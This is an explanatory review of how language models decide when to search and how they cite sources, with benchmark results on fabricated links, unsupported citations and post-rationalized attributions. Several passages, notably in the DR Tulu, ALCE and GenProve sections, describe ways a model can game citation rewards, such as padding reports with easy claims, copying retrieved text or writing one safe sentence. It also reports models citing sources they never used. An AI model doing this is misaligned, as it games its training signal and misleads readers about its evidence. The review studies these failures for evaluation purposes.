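Suppose the draft says that Joe Biden attended the University of Pennsylvania. Searching for that sentence could return misleading pages, so the program either removes the university's name from the query or searches for which university Biden attended.

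With GPT-3.5, FLARE correctly answered 51.0% of the questions in 2WikiMultihopQA, which require combining facts from several articles, compared with 39.4% for a single search at the start. Most of the gain came from using a draft of the next sentence as the search query. When the model searched at every sentence, regardless of uncertainty, it scored 48.8% with this query and 39.0% with the previous sentence as the query. Gains on more open-ended writing were only about a point, and there was no significant gain on ELI5, a set of questions that need long explanations.

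Later tests on other models are much less favourable. The table gives exact-match accuracy on 2WikiMultihopQA.

| Model and test | No search | One search | FLARE | Newer method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, Jiang and colleagues | 28.2% | 39.4% | 51.0% | – |
| Llama 3 8B, Li and colleagues | 17.4% | 24.1% | 19.7% | 35.2% (ETC) |
| OLMo-2 13B, Min and colleagues | 28.5% | 28.9% | 26.2% | 41.7% (QuCo-RAG) |
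| GPT-4.1, Min and colleagues | 54.7% | 60.0% | 49.8% | 64.6% (QuCo-RAG) |

ETC comes from Li, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Uncertainty Trends for Timely Retrieval in Dynamic RAG*. They checked 100 cases from DRAGIN, another method that searches when the model is uncertain, and found that the search came too late in about a third of them. ETC instead reacts to a sudden acceleration in the entropy $H_i$ of successive predictions:

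$$\Delta^2 H_i = H_{i+2} - 2H_{i+1} + H_i$$

When entropy goes from 0.2 to 0.3 to 1.4, the second increase is 1.0 larger than the first, which gives a value of 1.0. A steady rise gives 0. ETC doubled accuracy in the test by Li and colleagues. When Min and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B, the model scored 29.9% with ETC and 29.5% without any search.

*QuCo-RAG* (Min, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses counts of names in a training corpus of 4 trillion tokens, rather than the model's internal state, to decide when to search. It searches at the start if the names in the question are rare in the corpus. During writing, it searches again if a drafted sentence links two names that never occur near each other in the corpus. Both teams were promoting rivals to FLARE and may not have found FLARE's best settings.

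QuCo-RAG also writes its queries differently, so its full lead can't be attributed to the counts alone. A partial version that searches only at the start, using the original question as its query, allows a cleaner comparison. With OLMo-2 7B, this version reached 27.6%, compared with 23.7% for always searching once, and it ran a search on only about three-quarters of the questions. The counts evidently helped identify which questions would benefit from a search.

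### A sign of truth or of familiarity

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that a model's internal states mainly reflect whether it is recalling something from training, not whether its output is true. If a false answer rests on a strong learned association, the internal process resembles correct recall, so a probe or an uncertainty threshold could miss the confident error.

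Min and colleagues found that when the names in a question appeared at most ten times in the training corpus, FLARE and DRAGIN, which rely on the model's internal uncertainty, triggered searches but did about as well as no search at all. QuCo-RAG gained 10 to 17 points on the same questions. For names with between 11 and 1,000 mentions, the uncertainty-based methods became competitive. Min and colleagues suggest that a model's uncertainty is most informative when the model has partly learned a fact.

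Trained probes detect more than raw uncertainty does, but the signal may not be specific to the model that writes the text. Obeso and colleagues also fed each model's text to the other models and ran those models' probes on it, and the AUC was typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than for a probe on its own model's text. The probes may therefore respond partly to how plausible a name looks in context, which any capable model can judge, and only partly to a gap in the writing model's knowledge.

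## How are models made to cite their sources?

A citation gives the reader a passage to check a statement against, whereas probes and uncertainty scores estimate how likely the statement is to be true. When a model cites sources, hallucination also includes true statements that the cited source doesn't support.

### Three designs

In the most common design, the model cites sources as it writes. A search program adds numbered passages to the input, and the model is instructed to put a passage number after each sentence. The model can take facts from the passages, so they may improve the answer as well as provide its citations.

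In the second design, the model answers first. A program then searches for the passage that best matches each sentence and attaches it as the source. The passages therefore can't influence the answer.

In the third design, the model must quote. While it writes a quotation, the program allows only tokens that continue the text of a retrieved document. This guarantees that the quotation is genuine, but not that it is relevant. With all three designs, a model can cite a passage it did not use.

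### WebGPT

In *WebGPT*, an early system for citing web pages, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI trained GPT-3 to use a text-only web browser. At each step the model received a written summary of the current page and replied with a command, such as to search Bing, follow a link or scroll. Another command quoted an extract from the page, which the program saved with the page's title and domain name. After browsing, the model received the question and the saved extracts and wrote its answer from them.

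GPT-3 did not know these commands, so Nakano and colleagues first trained it on about 6,000 examples of people using the browser. They then showed people pairs of answers with references and collected about 21,500 judgements of which was better. The references let people judge accuracy without doing their own research. From these judgements they trained a reward model, which gives each answer a score $r$. The difference between two scores determines the predicted chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B:

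$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 1 gives 73%.

The best WebGPT system used a 175-billion-parameter model to generate 64 answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. On questions from ELI5, people preferred its answers to those of the human browser users 56% of the time, and to the top-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time when its citations were removed. On TruthfulQA, 75% of its answers were true, but only 54% were both true and informative.

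These preferences concern whole answers. They don't reveal how many individual claims had support.

### GopherCite

Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, measured support directly. Their system, GopherCite, used DeepMind's Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters. It answers a question in four steps:

1. The program sends the question to Google Search and retrieves the top pages.
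2. The model reads one page at a time and writes many candidate answers, up to 64 in total.
3. A reward model scores each candidate.
4. The program shows the user the candidate with the highest score.

Each candidate has three marked fields: a claim, the title of a page, and a quotation from that page. For a question about Scooby-Doo, the claim is "A Great Dane dog" and the quotation is a sentence from an article about the cartoon. The program tracks which field the model is writing. It allows any token in the claim, but in the quotation it removes the logits of all tokens that would break the match with the retrieved text. If a page contains "an axial tilt of about 23.4°" and the quotation so far is "axial tilt of", the model can only continue with "about", unless the same words occur elsewhere in the text.

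After a short round of training, the model already quoted perfectly about 75% of the time without this constraint. The constraint keeps quotations exact but does not make them useful. When Menick and colleagues applied it to Gopher before this training, raters approved only 20.7% of the ELI5 answers. A simpler baseline, which let Gopher answer freely and then picked the sentences on the page with the most similar wording, reached 42.1% approval. That baseline also chose among several answers, which may explain part of its lead.

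The raters judged whether each answer was plausible, meaning that it would be a reasonable reply in a conversation, and whether it was supported, meaning that the quotation was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true. They also chose the better of two answers, and Menick and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model on about 33,000 such pairs.

They used the reward model both to choose among finished candidates, as in the steps above, and for reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning adjusts the language model's parameters so that its answers earn higher scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. The table shows the share of answers that were both plausible and supported.

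| GopherCite | Natural Questions subset | ELI5 subset |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on good examples, one answer | 50.4% | 36.4% |
| With reinforcement learning, one answer | 60.9% | 46.3% |
| Trained on good examples, best of 64 | 80.0% | 57.9% |
| With reinforcement learning, best of several | 74.8% (of 64) | 66.9% (of 16) |

Choosing among candidates helped more than reinforcement learning. On the short factual questions from Natural Questions, choosing added about 30 points to the basic model's score, while reinforcement learning added 10, and the two together did worse than choosing alone. Menick and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning made the candidates too similar for the choice to matter much. The subsets had only 115 and 121 questions, so each figure's margin of error is 6 to 8 points. Human-written answers with evidence scored 83.5% on the first subset, so 80% is close to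 the ceiling for this measure.

The reward score also helped to identify answers to withhold. When the system declined the 30% of questions with the lowest scores, the share of good answers among the rest rose to about 90% on Natural Questions and 80% on ELI5. For every 100 questions from Natural Questions, this reduced the number of bad answers from about 20 to 7, but also reduced the number of good ones from about 80 to 63.

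### Supported but false

Menick and colleagues then tested GopherCite on TruthfulQA. Raters found 59.3% of its answers plausible and supported, but only 22.4% truthful. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, the system answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. When asked what firemen do to houses that contain controversial books, it answered "burn them" and quoted a summary of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*.

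They explain that support only links a claim to some document, which may be fiction, satire or advertising. Requiring a quotation makes this worse. Hardly anyone publishes a page stating that Red Bull doesn't make people grow wings, so a model that must quote has nothing to support the true answer with. The model did better when asked how much of the brain people use, because there are articles debunking the 10% myth. A quotation can also come from an unreliable page, or from a single study whose result others failed to replicate.

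The citing system gave more false answers than plain Gopher. The share of truthful answers fell from 31.0% to 22.4%, while the share of informative ones rose from 82.2% to 96.9%. The share that were both truthful and informative hardly changed, from 21.2% to 22.2%. As with several decoding methods on this test, the model mostly replaced uninformative answers with false ones, but here the false answers came with a genuine quotation.

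### Citation recall and citation precision

Human ratings are expensive, so *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) introduced ALCE, a test that scores citations automatically. It uses a separate model trained to predict whether one text implies another. The value $\phi(C, s)$ is 1 if that model predicts that the passages $C$, joined together, imply the sentence $s$, and 0 otherwise.

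**Citation recall** is the share of sentences that are supported by the passages they cite. A sentence $s_i$ counts as supported if it has at least one citation and $\phi(C_i, s_i) = 1$, where $C_i$ are the passages it cites.

**Citation precision** is the share of citations that are useful. A citation $c$ is irrelevant if it doesn't support the sentence alone and the other citations support the sentence without it:

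$$\phi(c, s_i) = 0 \quad \text{and} \quad \phi(C_i \setminus \{c\}, s_i) = 1$$

A citation counts towards precision if its sentence is supported and the citation isn't irrelevant. If two passages each support the sentence, both count, because Gao and colleagues did not want to penalise writers for citing more than one good source.

In a made-up example, an answer about Canberra has four sentences. Passage 1 describes the choice of the site in 1908. Passage 2 gives Melbourne as the seat of Parliament until 1927, and passage 3 describes the opening of Parliament in Canberra that year. Passage 4 describes a competition to design the city but doesn't name the winner.

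| Sentence | Cites | Supported | Useful citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia chose the site of Canberra in 1908. | 1 | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| Parliament moved there from Melbourne in 1927. | 1, 2, 3 | Yes | 2 of 3 |
| An American couple designed the city. | 4 | No | 0 of 1 |
| More than 400,000 people live there. | – | No | – |

The cited passages support two of the four sentences, so citation recall is 50%. For the second sentence, passages 2 and 3 are both necessary and passage 1 adds nothing. Three of the five citations are useful, so citation precision is 60%. Neither score reflects that all four sentences are true.

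Gao and colleagues found that a system could earn almost perfect scores on both citation measures by repeating the top search result and citing it, so they also measure how fluent the answer is and how much of the expected information it contains.

### Does the order of writing and citing matter?

Gao and colleagues compared the first two designs with ChatGPT on ambiguous factual questions that need several short answers.

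| ChatGPT, 2023 | Expected answers included | Citation recall | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cites while writing | 40.4% | 73.6% | 72.5% |
| Same, keeping the best of four by citation recall | 40.2% | 84.8% | 81.6% |
| Answers from memory, program adds sources | 38.3% | 26.7% | 26.7% |

When the model wrote from memory, it included almost as many of the expected answers as when it used the passages. But about 73% of its sentences had no supporting citation, compared with 26% when it cited while writing. Some of the unsupported sentences were probably true, but the program attached the wrong passage to them.

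Keeping the best of four answers cut unsupported sentences from 26% to 15%, with no gain in expected answers. The system chose answers using the same measure that the table reports, which inflates the improvement, but human raters also found the citations better.

Adding citations afterwards works much better when the model has been given the passages. *A Library of LLM Intrinsics for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes an add-on for an 8-billion-parameter Granite model that inserts citations into a finished answer. When the add-on replaced Llama 3.1 70B's own citations in its ALCE answers, citation recall fell from 61.4% to 54.8% and precision rose from 58.1% to 65.9%. The answers were otherwise unchanged, so citation scores can move by several points without any change to the statements.

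### How DR Tulu rewards citations

Developers now use scores like these as training rewards. DR Tulu is an open model with 8 billion parameters, first released in November 2025, that searches the web and scientific papers and writes long reports. Shao, Asai and colleagues (*DR Tulu*, 2026) trained it first on example reports, mostly written by GPT-5, and then with reinforcement learning. The main reward was based on a list of criteria for each question, which another model wrote and kept updating. A smaller reward covered citations.

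To calculate the citation reward, a program splits the report into claims, and a judge model rates each claim $c$ twice:

- **Recall**, $r(c)$, is 1 if the cited text fully supports the claim, 0.5 if it partly does and 0 if it doesn't. A claim without a citation gets 1 if it needs none and 0 if it needs one.
- **Precision**, $p(c)$, is 1 if the cited text is relevant to the claim and 0 if it isn't. A claim without a citation gets 1.

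The program combines the two ratings for each claim and averages the results over all claims:

$$f(c) = \frac{2\, r(c)\, p(c)}{r(c) + p(c)}, \qquad \bar{F} = \text{average of } f(c)$$

If both ratings are 0, $f(c)$ is 0. The format score $R_{\text{format}}$ is the share of cited source numbers that actually exist among the retrieved texts, which penalizes invented references. The reward is

$$0.6\,\bar{F} + 0.4\,R_{\text{format}}$$

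In the Canberra answer, the first two sentences each score 1. The third scores 0 because passage 4 is relevant but doesn't support it, and the fourth scores 0 because it needs a citation but has none. The average is 0.5 and all the source numbers exist, so the reward is 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7. The superfluous citation in the second sentence doesn't lower the reward, since the judge rates all the text cited for a claim together. This makes precision more lenient here than in ALCE.

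A model can raise this reward by finding a source for the last two sentences or by deleting them, which gives a reward of 1. But because the reward depends on the share of unsupported claims in a report rather than their number, the model can also keep both sentences and add four easy ones with good sources, which raises the average to 6/8 and the reward to 0.85.

Copying is another shortcut, as it was in ALCE. Shao and colleagues note that a model can maximize citation precision by repeating retrieved text word for word. The updated criteria can penalize this behaviour once it appears.

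### What improved in DR Tulu

Reinforcement learning raised DR Tulu's citation precision from 65.3% to 90.5% on ScholarQA-CS2, a test of questions about scientific literature. It also raised citation recall, the share of claims with adequate support, from 51.6% to 71.6%.

More citations alone would not have raised precision, so the citations must also have matched their claims better. But a comparison between systems suggests that recall depends heavily on how densely a system cites. The third column is calculated from the published citation counts and answer lengths.

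| System | Citations per answer | Citations relative to length (DR Tulu = 1) | Citation precision | Citation recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro with search | 8.6 | 0.35 | 68.5% | 29.4% |
| GPT-5 with search | 28.1 | 0.63 | 67.8% | 45.6% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 79.6 | 0.65 | 77.4% | 43.1% |
| DR Tulu | 35.8 | 1.00 | 90.5% | 71.6% |
| Ai2 ScholarQA | 61.2 | 1.54 | 92.4% | 81.2% |

OpenAI Deep Research gave the most citations, but its answers were more than three times as long as DR Tulu's, and many of its claims had no citation. The three systems with the sparsest citations had the lowest recall. For OpenAI Deep Research and GPT-5, Shao and colleagues had to download the linked pages and check claims against the full text, which may have lowered these two systems' scores. They don't report how many citations DR Tulu gave before reinforcement learning, so its gain in recall could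 have come from dropping unsupported claims, correcting them, or attaching sources to claims it would have made anyway.

There is little sign that the model's facts became more accurate. Its accuracy on SimpleQA was 75.5% before reinforcement learning and 75.9% after 1,000 steps. SimpleQA is an indirect test, because it consists of short questions and the training used only long reports.

It is also unclear how much the citation reward contributed. Shao and colleagues continued training the model from step 650 in two runs, one with the citation reward and one without. At step 1,300, the run without it scored 86.7 on ScholarQA-CS2 and the run with it scored 86.4. Citation precision and recall make up half of that score, so the reward had apparently either had its effect by step 650 or never been essential. In the main run, however, they switched the reward off at step 650 and had to switch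 it back on at step 3,350 because the citations had become worse. The criteria alone seem to have kept citations good for a while, but not for thousands of steps.

Later systems keep the same arrangement. *DEEPRUBRIC* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives per-claim citation quality a weight of 0.2 in the total reward and the criteria a weight of 0.5.

### GenProve: labelling how a source supports a sentence

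A citation number doesn't tell the reader whether the model copied a fact or drew a conclusion from it. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GenProve*, trained Qwen3-8B to add this information. After each sentence, the model lists the source sentences it rests on and labels each link as one of three kinds:

- **Quotation**: the sentence copies or closely paraphrases the source.
- **Compression**: it summarizes information from one or more source sentences.
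- **Inference**: it draws a conclusion that follows from the source.

The training data came from existing questions and answers. GPT-4o proposed the links, and human annotators checked them. After training the model on about 12,500 of these examples, Wei and colleagues used reinforcement learning with two rewards. One measures how closely each sentence resembles the reference answer. The other compares the model's links with the reference links, and a link counts as correct only if the document, the sentence and the label all match. If the model finds both correct source sentences but labels one wrongly, precision, recall and the combined score are all 1/2.

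| Training | Links correct (F1) | Overlap with reference answer (BLEU) | Overall rating by a judge model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5 | 35.6 | 2.25 |
| Examples only | 50.5 | 41.8 | 2.62 |
| Examples, then both rewards | 51.2 | 42.2 | 3.14 |
| Examples, then link reward only | 60.3 | 24.6 | 2.71 |
| Examples, then similarity reward only | 24.7 | 11.9 | 2.20 |

Most of the gain in correct links came from the examples. Rewarding only the links added another 10 points but made the text much less similar to the reference answers. Rewarding only similarity reduced even the overlap with those answers. One likely reason is that this reward averages over the sentences the model writes, so a model can score highly by writing one safe sentence and leaving out the rest.

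With both rewards, the automatic scores for links and overlap barely changed, but the judge's rating rose by half a point. Wei and colleagues attribute the rise to a better balance between the two goals, although neither automatic score shows what improved.

When only the document had to match, the F1 score was 92.4, so the model usually found the right document but often missed the exact sentence or label. Wei and colleagues report a lead of 11 points over earlier systems, but the lead means little because some of the scores they list for those systems are identical to the ones Gao and colleagues published for ALCE. ALCE uses different questions and checks whether citations support the text, rather than whether they match reference links.

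The same distinction limits the main result, because a link to a different source sentence that supports the claim equally well counts as an error. The model may also have partly learned the annotators' habits. Wei and colleagues don't report how many sentences lacked support before and after training, so we can't tell from their scores whether unsupported statements became rarer. All the models they tested were best at labelling quotations and much worse at labelling compression and inference. The labels are therefore least reliable for the claims that take the most work to check, since readers can verify a quotation at a glance.

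## Do the cited sources support the claims?

A cited source may not exist, may be about something else, or may be about the right subject but not support the claim. Even a source that supports the claim may not have influenced the answer, if the model wrote from memory and then looked for something to cite. A program can find dead links in seconds, but checking support requires reading the source, and finding out whether the model used it requires an experiment on the model.

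### Sources that don't exist

In 2023 a judge sanctioned a New York lawyer for a brief that cited court cases ChatGPT had invented. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tests whether models still invent references when they can search the web. It cites an earlier count of references from models without search, in which GPT-3.5 fabricated 55% of its scholarly references and GPT-4 fabricated 18%.

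Rao and colleagues collected the web addresses that ten commercial systems had cited in answers to research questions. Eight were models with a search tool, and two were deep research agents, which search in many steps and write long reports. A program requested each address and, if the page didn't load, looked for a saved copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. The researchers counted a dead address with a saved copy as stale and one without a copy as fabricated.

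| System | Addresses checked | Fabricated | Stale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 4,121 | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 4.8% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4.1 with search | 336 | 5.4% | 0% |
| GPT-4o search preview | 387 | 8.8% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 11,309 | 13.3% | 5.2% |

Stale addresses are a sign that a system retrieved pages that have since gone offline. The four OpenAI models with a search tool produced no stale addresses, so they may have made up some addresses instead of copying them from search results.

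Rao and colleagues conclude that research agents fabricate web addresses more often than search models do (10.7% against 4.8%). But Gemini's agent supplied nearly three-quarters of the agents' addresses, and OpenAI's agent fabricated them less often than six of the eight search models. They also describe the fabrication rates as lower bounds, but the rates could also be too high, because a real page that disappeared before it was archived counts as fabricated.

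One remedy for dead links is urlhealth, a small program that a model can call to test its own links and replace the bad ones. On 435 questions, the share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The true rates are probably one or two percentage points higher. The program could not classify 10 to 20% of the addresses, often because a site blocked it, and a closer check of 600 such addresses found 11% dead.

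GPT-5.1 also cited about 11 links per question with the tool, versus 46 in a larger test without it, so it may have dropped many links instead of correcting them. The much smaller GPT-5 nano called the tool but kept proposing links the tool had already flagged, and 7.5% of its final links were dead. A developer could prevent fabricated links by letting the system cite only pages it has opened.

### Working links that don't back the claim

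A working link is weak evidence that the cited page supports a claim. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models search the web and write reports with citations. A program matched each sentence to its citations and downloaded the cited pages. A judge model then decided whether each page was on the same topic as the sentence and whether it supported the sentence's facts.

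| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.8% | 60.6% | 34.3% |

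GPT-5.4 had the best links of the large commercial models, but the support its sources gave for its claims was among the weakest. A reader who only clicked on a few citations would see working pages on the right subject and could easily conclude that the report is sound.

The last column measures whether the cited pages support the claims, not whether the claims are true, and the method probably makes the scores too low. The judge gave a zero whether the page contradicted the facts, left them out, or was unclear about them. The program also applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it. If a model writes three sentences of general background and then a cited statistic, the page has to support all four sentences. Onweller and colleagues adjusted the judge after reviewing 50 to 100 of its decisions by hand, but they don't report how often it agreed with people.

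These problems affect every model, so they matter less for comparisons between them. In a second experiment, Onweller and colleagues varied the maximum number of tool calls, such as searches, that a model could make before writing.

| Share of citations that support the facts | 2 calls | 10 calls | 50 calls | 100 calls | 150 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 78.6% | 45.9% | 38.0% | 37.2% | 16.7% |
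| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.0% | 74.4% | 61.2% | 58.7% | 57.9% |

Relevance stayed above 92% throughout. Onweller and colleagues attribute the decline to information overload, in which the model mixes up facts from too many pages. But a model that has made only two calls has little material and may write a few simple claims that stay close to it. After more searching, it could make more ambitious claims, which are harder to support. An experiment that held the claims constant could separate the two explanations.

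### HalluHard

Fan and colleagues built HalluHard to test whether cited sources support a model's claims on difficult questions. It has 950 opening questions about law, medical guidelines, research papers and programming. After each of the first two answers, another model asks a follow-up question, so every conversation has three turns. The tested model must cite a source for each factual claim.

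Outside programming, a judge model splits each answer into claims, searches for the cited sources and reads their full text, including PDFs. A claim counts as a hallucination if the source doesn't exist or doesn't contain what the answer attributes to it. For example, one answer cites the real paper that introduced SimpleQA for the claim that the test covers "time-sensitive knowledge", but according to the paper, the correct answers must not change over time. In programming, the judge looks for invented packages and functions, and the whole answer counts as a hallucination if it contains even one.

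| Hallucination rate | Law | Research | Medicine | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% | 60.0% |
| Same, with web search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% | 53.8% |
| Same, with web search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% | 38.2% |

Without web search, a model has to cite papers and guidelines from memory, so the very high rates for research and medicine are to be expected. Web search helped a great deal in those two areas, but it didn't help GPT-5.2 with law or Claude with programming.

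For the research questions, Fan and colleagues also measured bad references separately from content that the source didn't support. With web search, the share of claims with a bad reference fell from 38.6% to 7.0% for Claude and from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2. The share with unsupported content fell from 83.9% to 29.5% for Claude, but only from 73.8% to 51.6% for GPT-5.2. Search therefore mostly solved the problem of finding a real source, but did much less to make the models report it correctly.

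One reason may be that the models could not open PDF files from the links they found, and many papers exist mainly as PDFs. GPT-5.2 cited research papers more often, while Claude cited more encyclopedias. Some of Claude's lead may therefore come from choosing sources that are easier to read.

Depending on the model, 3 to 20% of the wrong references in the first answer reappeared later in the conversation. The model's input includes its earlier answers, so a false reference in them looks like established material.

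The judge is fairly reliable. Two human annotators agreed with each other on 92.5% of claims, and the judge's decisions about content matched theirs on 87.9% of those. But Fan and colleagues chose topics where detailed knowledge is rare, so these rates don't apply to everyday questions.

### Where a research system loses the support

Many deep research systems divide the work among several agents, each a model with its own task. Searchers summarize web pages, researchers turn the summaries into notes, and an orchestrator writes the report. A citation can get lost at any handover. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traced unsupported sentences back through three open systems. Citation recall was 58.7% for Nvidia's AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit.

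They compared each agent's output with the input it had received and distinguished four mistakes:

- **Hallucination**: nothing in the input supports the sentence.
- **Uncited input**: the sentence rests on a note that had no citation.
- **Uncited output**: the input had a citation, but the agent left it out.
- **Insufficient citations**: the agent kept some of the necessary citations but not all.

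In AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in the final reports came from the orchestrator. About 31% of all the errors were hallucinations, and most of the others were lost or incomplete citations. In TrajectoryKit, which runs on a much smaller model, 95% of the errors were hallucinations. Its orchestrator often attached an invented statistic to a source that didn't contain it.

The share of final errors attributed to the orchestrator is probably too high, because the tracing starts with the final report and stops at the first mistake it finds. If a researcher invents a figure and the orchestrator then drops the citation, the method attributes the error to the orchestrator. AI-Q's researcher made mistakes in 70.8% of its sampled sentences, compared with 30.9% for the orchestrator, yet the method traced only 14.8% of the final errors to the researcher.

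Agents that worked with one document at a time made mistakes far less often. AI-Q's mistake rate was 3.8% for extracts from single pages and 62.0% for summaries of several pages. Hirsch and colleagues therefore gave the orchestrator the original extracts instead of the researcher's notes. On a larger set of questions, citation recall rose from 64.5% to 69.7% and citation precision from 87.6% to 94.1%. Adding one instruction not to use uncited information raised recall by almost the same amount. With 50 questions and standard errors of 3 to 4 points on each recall figure, chance could account for part of these gains.

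### The planting test

A citation can pass all of these checks even if the model never used the source. Suppose a model has learned in training that Berlin is the capital of Germany. It can write the answer without a source, then find a passage that mentions Berlin and cite it. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls this post-rationalization. The paper defines a citation as faithful only if the source supports the statement and also helped cause the model to write it.

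The researchers reasoned that if a model chooses citations by matching words, copying words from its answer into another document should lead it to cite that document. They tested this on Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that its developer, Cohere, had trained to cite. They took short phrases from its answers, such as "Emperor penguin", added each to a document that the model hadn't cited for it, and then asked the same question again.

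The model now cited the document in 57% of cases when it was relevant but had not been cited, 55% when the model had already cited it for something else, and 12% when it was a random document. These percentages cover only the new answers in which the phrase appeared again. Command R+ can cite several documents for one phrase, so some of these citations may be additions rather than replacements.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test under stricter conditions with Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters:

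1. The model answers a question from five passages and ends each sentence with exactly one citation.
2. A program copies four consecutive words from a sentence to the end of a passage that the model had not cited for it. The original source stays in the input.
3. The model answers again, and the program checks whether the matching sentence now cites the altered passage.

In one case, the model answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. After the program added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited that summary, though its answer hardly changed.

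Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same model, using reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. The table shows how often the citation moved to the altered passage.

| Questions | No planted words | Qwen2.5-7B | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0% | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
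| QAMPARI | 0% | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 0% | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 0% | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

The zeros follow from the design, because removing the four words restores the original input, and greedy decoding then produces the original answer, which did not cite that passage. The control matters more when the model had already cited the passage for another sentence. The model cited such passages somewhere in the answer 79 to 90% of the time after planting and 100% of the time without it, so planting did not raise the rate.

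RAGTruth uses web pages instead of Wikipedia and has longer answers, and Khan and Bhuyan can't tell which difference explains its low rate. Either way, a model's rate depends heavily on the material.

Training for correct answers did not make the citations more faithful. The only statistically significant difference was an increase of 3 points for R-Search on RAGTruth. The experiment could reliably detect changes of about 7 points, so it could have missed a smaller improvement. Khan and Bhuyan also gave the agents fixed passages instead of letting them search, although the agents had been trained to search in several steps. The result still makes sense, because the training rewards didn't penalize wrong citations. Systems whose rewards include citation quality, such as DR Tulu, might behave differently, but these rewards measure whether a source supports the claim, not whether the model used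 the source to write it.

Khan and Bhuyan's test doesn't quite establish their claim that roughly one in seven citations on the Wikipedia questions is unfaithful. It shows that copying a few words into another passage can redirect a citation, but the first answer may well have come from the article that the model originally cited. A citation that stays in place could also be unfaithful, if the model answered from its training and then cited the best match. Citing the passage with the copied words is also partly reasonable, since it now contains some of the claim. Khan and Bhuyan mention this last objection themselves but have not checked by hand how often it applies.

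### Changing the fact instead

A more direct test is to change the fact in the sources and see whether the answer changes too. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, replaced a number, usually a year, with a false one in every retrieved passage. The model had used the passages if it gave the false number, and had answered from memory if it gave the original.

The share of answers from memory ranged from 1.2% for the smallest Qwen2.5 model (0.5 billion parameters) to 13.3% for the largest (14 billion), and was 15.7% for Llama 3.1 8B. Larger models store more facts, so they can answer from memory more often. In the four larger models, 89 to 100% of the answers from memory included a citation, about the same as for answers from the passages.

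The rates depend on how implausible the false number is. For the largest Qwen model, the share was 8.5% when the false year was off by 2 to 5 years and 17.6% when it was off by 120 to 200. A model that rejects an absurd date may have read the passage carefully. In about a quarter of all cases, this model gave both the false date and the correct one and flagged the source as apparently wrong, as a careful human writer would.

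Abbas and colleagues also tested whether automatic support checks can detect answers given from memory. The checks used models trained to judge whether one text implies another, like those ALCE uses to score citations, and did no better than chance. Abbas and colleagues conclude that support checks can't detect these answers, because a model that answers from memory picks a source that agrees with its answer.

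That argument is sound for ordinary sources, but their experiment doesn't show it, because they had removed the true number from all the passages and no source could agree with an answer from memory. None of Qwen2.5-7B's 35 answers from memory cited a passage that contained the answer's number, so a good support check should have rejected all of them. The result is mainly evidence that these checkers overlook wrong dates, which also casts doubt on citation scores that rely on the checkers.

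Comparing the model's predictions with and without the passages worked better, with an average AUC of 0.79. But answers from memory are rare, and at best 45% of the answers this method flagged had come from memory. The method also mostly detects whether the model could answer from memory, and a model that could may still take the answer from the source.

### Does it matter whether the model used the source?

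If a source supports a claim, it arguably doesn't matter whether the model used that source to produce the answer. Someone who opens the article about Heath Ledger will learn that he played the Joker, however the model arrived at the name. People also often cite sources for things they already know. A doctor may know a dose by heart and look up a reference only when writing it down. Sources that fail to support the claims also seem to be the bigger problem at present, since this affected about 30 to 40% of claims in HalluHard even with web search.

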